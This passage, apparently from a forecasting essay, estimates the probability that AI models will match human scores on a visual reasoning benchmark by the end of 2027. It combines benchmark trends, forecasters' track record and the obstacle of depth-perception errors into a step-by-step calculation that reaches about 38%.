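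Experts can also point to obstacles that a series of scores doesn't show. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows six tasks on which Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer three times in a row. In one, a flag is blowing towards the camera, but all three models answered that the wind was blowing from right to left. Elorian picked these examples, so they don't show how common such failures are, but the errors are clearly not random.

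Judging depth is probably the most important of these obstacles. Guo and colleagues attribute 776 failures by 24 models to treating things that overlap in a picture as if they were lined up in space, as in the lightbulb task. That is about 32 tasks per model. A model that failed just those 32 would score 94% and could make only four more errors without falling below people. The labels are rough, and the best models probably make fewer such errors than average. Even so, a model is unlikely to reach 93.1% without getting much better at judging depth.

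Visual weaknesses may be quick to fix. Infobae reports that Elorian built Glimpse with a small team and a few hundred chips, starting from an open model, and that in the company's own tests Glimpse beat Astra at counting objects and reading scientific charts. If independent tests agree, large companies may have put too little effort into these skills. An expert who takes today's failures as proof of a fundamental limit could then be just as wrong as someone who extrapolates from two data points.

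### Combining the evidence into one probability

A forecaster can combine the trend, the track record and the obstacle as follows. Several of the numbers are judgements, so it helps to write them down.

1. **Required pace.** Argon's log-odds are 0.22. To reach 2.60 between 13 October 2026 and 31 December 2027, the best score has to rise by 1.96 log-odds units a year.
2. **Past pace.** From Fable 5 to Argon, the score rose at a rate of 2.5 units a year, but over only four months. CharXiv offers a longer comparison. The best score on its reasoning questions went from 47.1% to 81.4% in 17 months, or 1.1 units a year.
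3. **Probability from the trends.** Assume there is a two-thirds chance that the future pace will be between half and double the past one, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The first trend then gives a 63% chance of reaching the required pace, and the second gives 21%. With equal weights, the average is 42%.
4. **Track record.** Models did better than forecast on nine of the 13 contest questions. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the probability from 42% to 52%. A larger correction would be hard to justify, because only three of those questions involved images and the trends already include much of the progress that forecasters missed.
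5. **Obstacle.** Assume a 30% chance that errors about depth remain common through 2027, and that a model would then have only a 5% chance of matching people. The result is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 52%, or about 38%.

The final probability depends most on the choice of trend. Using only the trend from Fable 5 to Argon gives 52%, and using only the CharXiv trend gives 22%. Doubling the chance that the obstacle persists lowers the final probability from 38% to 24%. Step 5 may also count some difficulties twice, because the CharXiv trend already reflects how long companies took to fix earlier visual weaknesses.

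The method of averaging matters less here, since averaging the two trends' log-odds instead of their probabilities gives 40% rather than 42%. The difference is much larger when forecasts disagree strongly. A 50% forecast and a 1% forecast average to about 26% as probabilities but 9% as log-odds. A forecaster should therefore choose the method before seeing the numbers.

New scores will show fairly soon whether 38% is too high or too low. At the required pace, the best model would score about 83% by the end of June 2027. If the best score is still around 65% then, a forecaster should lower the probability sharply, unless a newly released model has just made a large jump.
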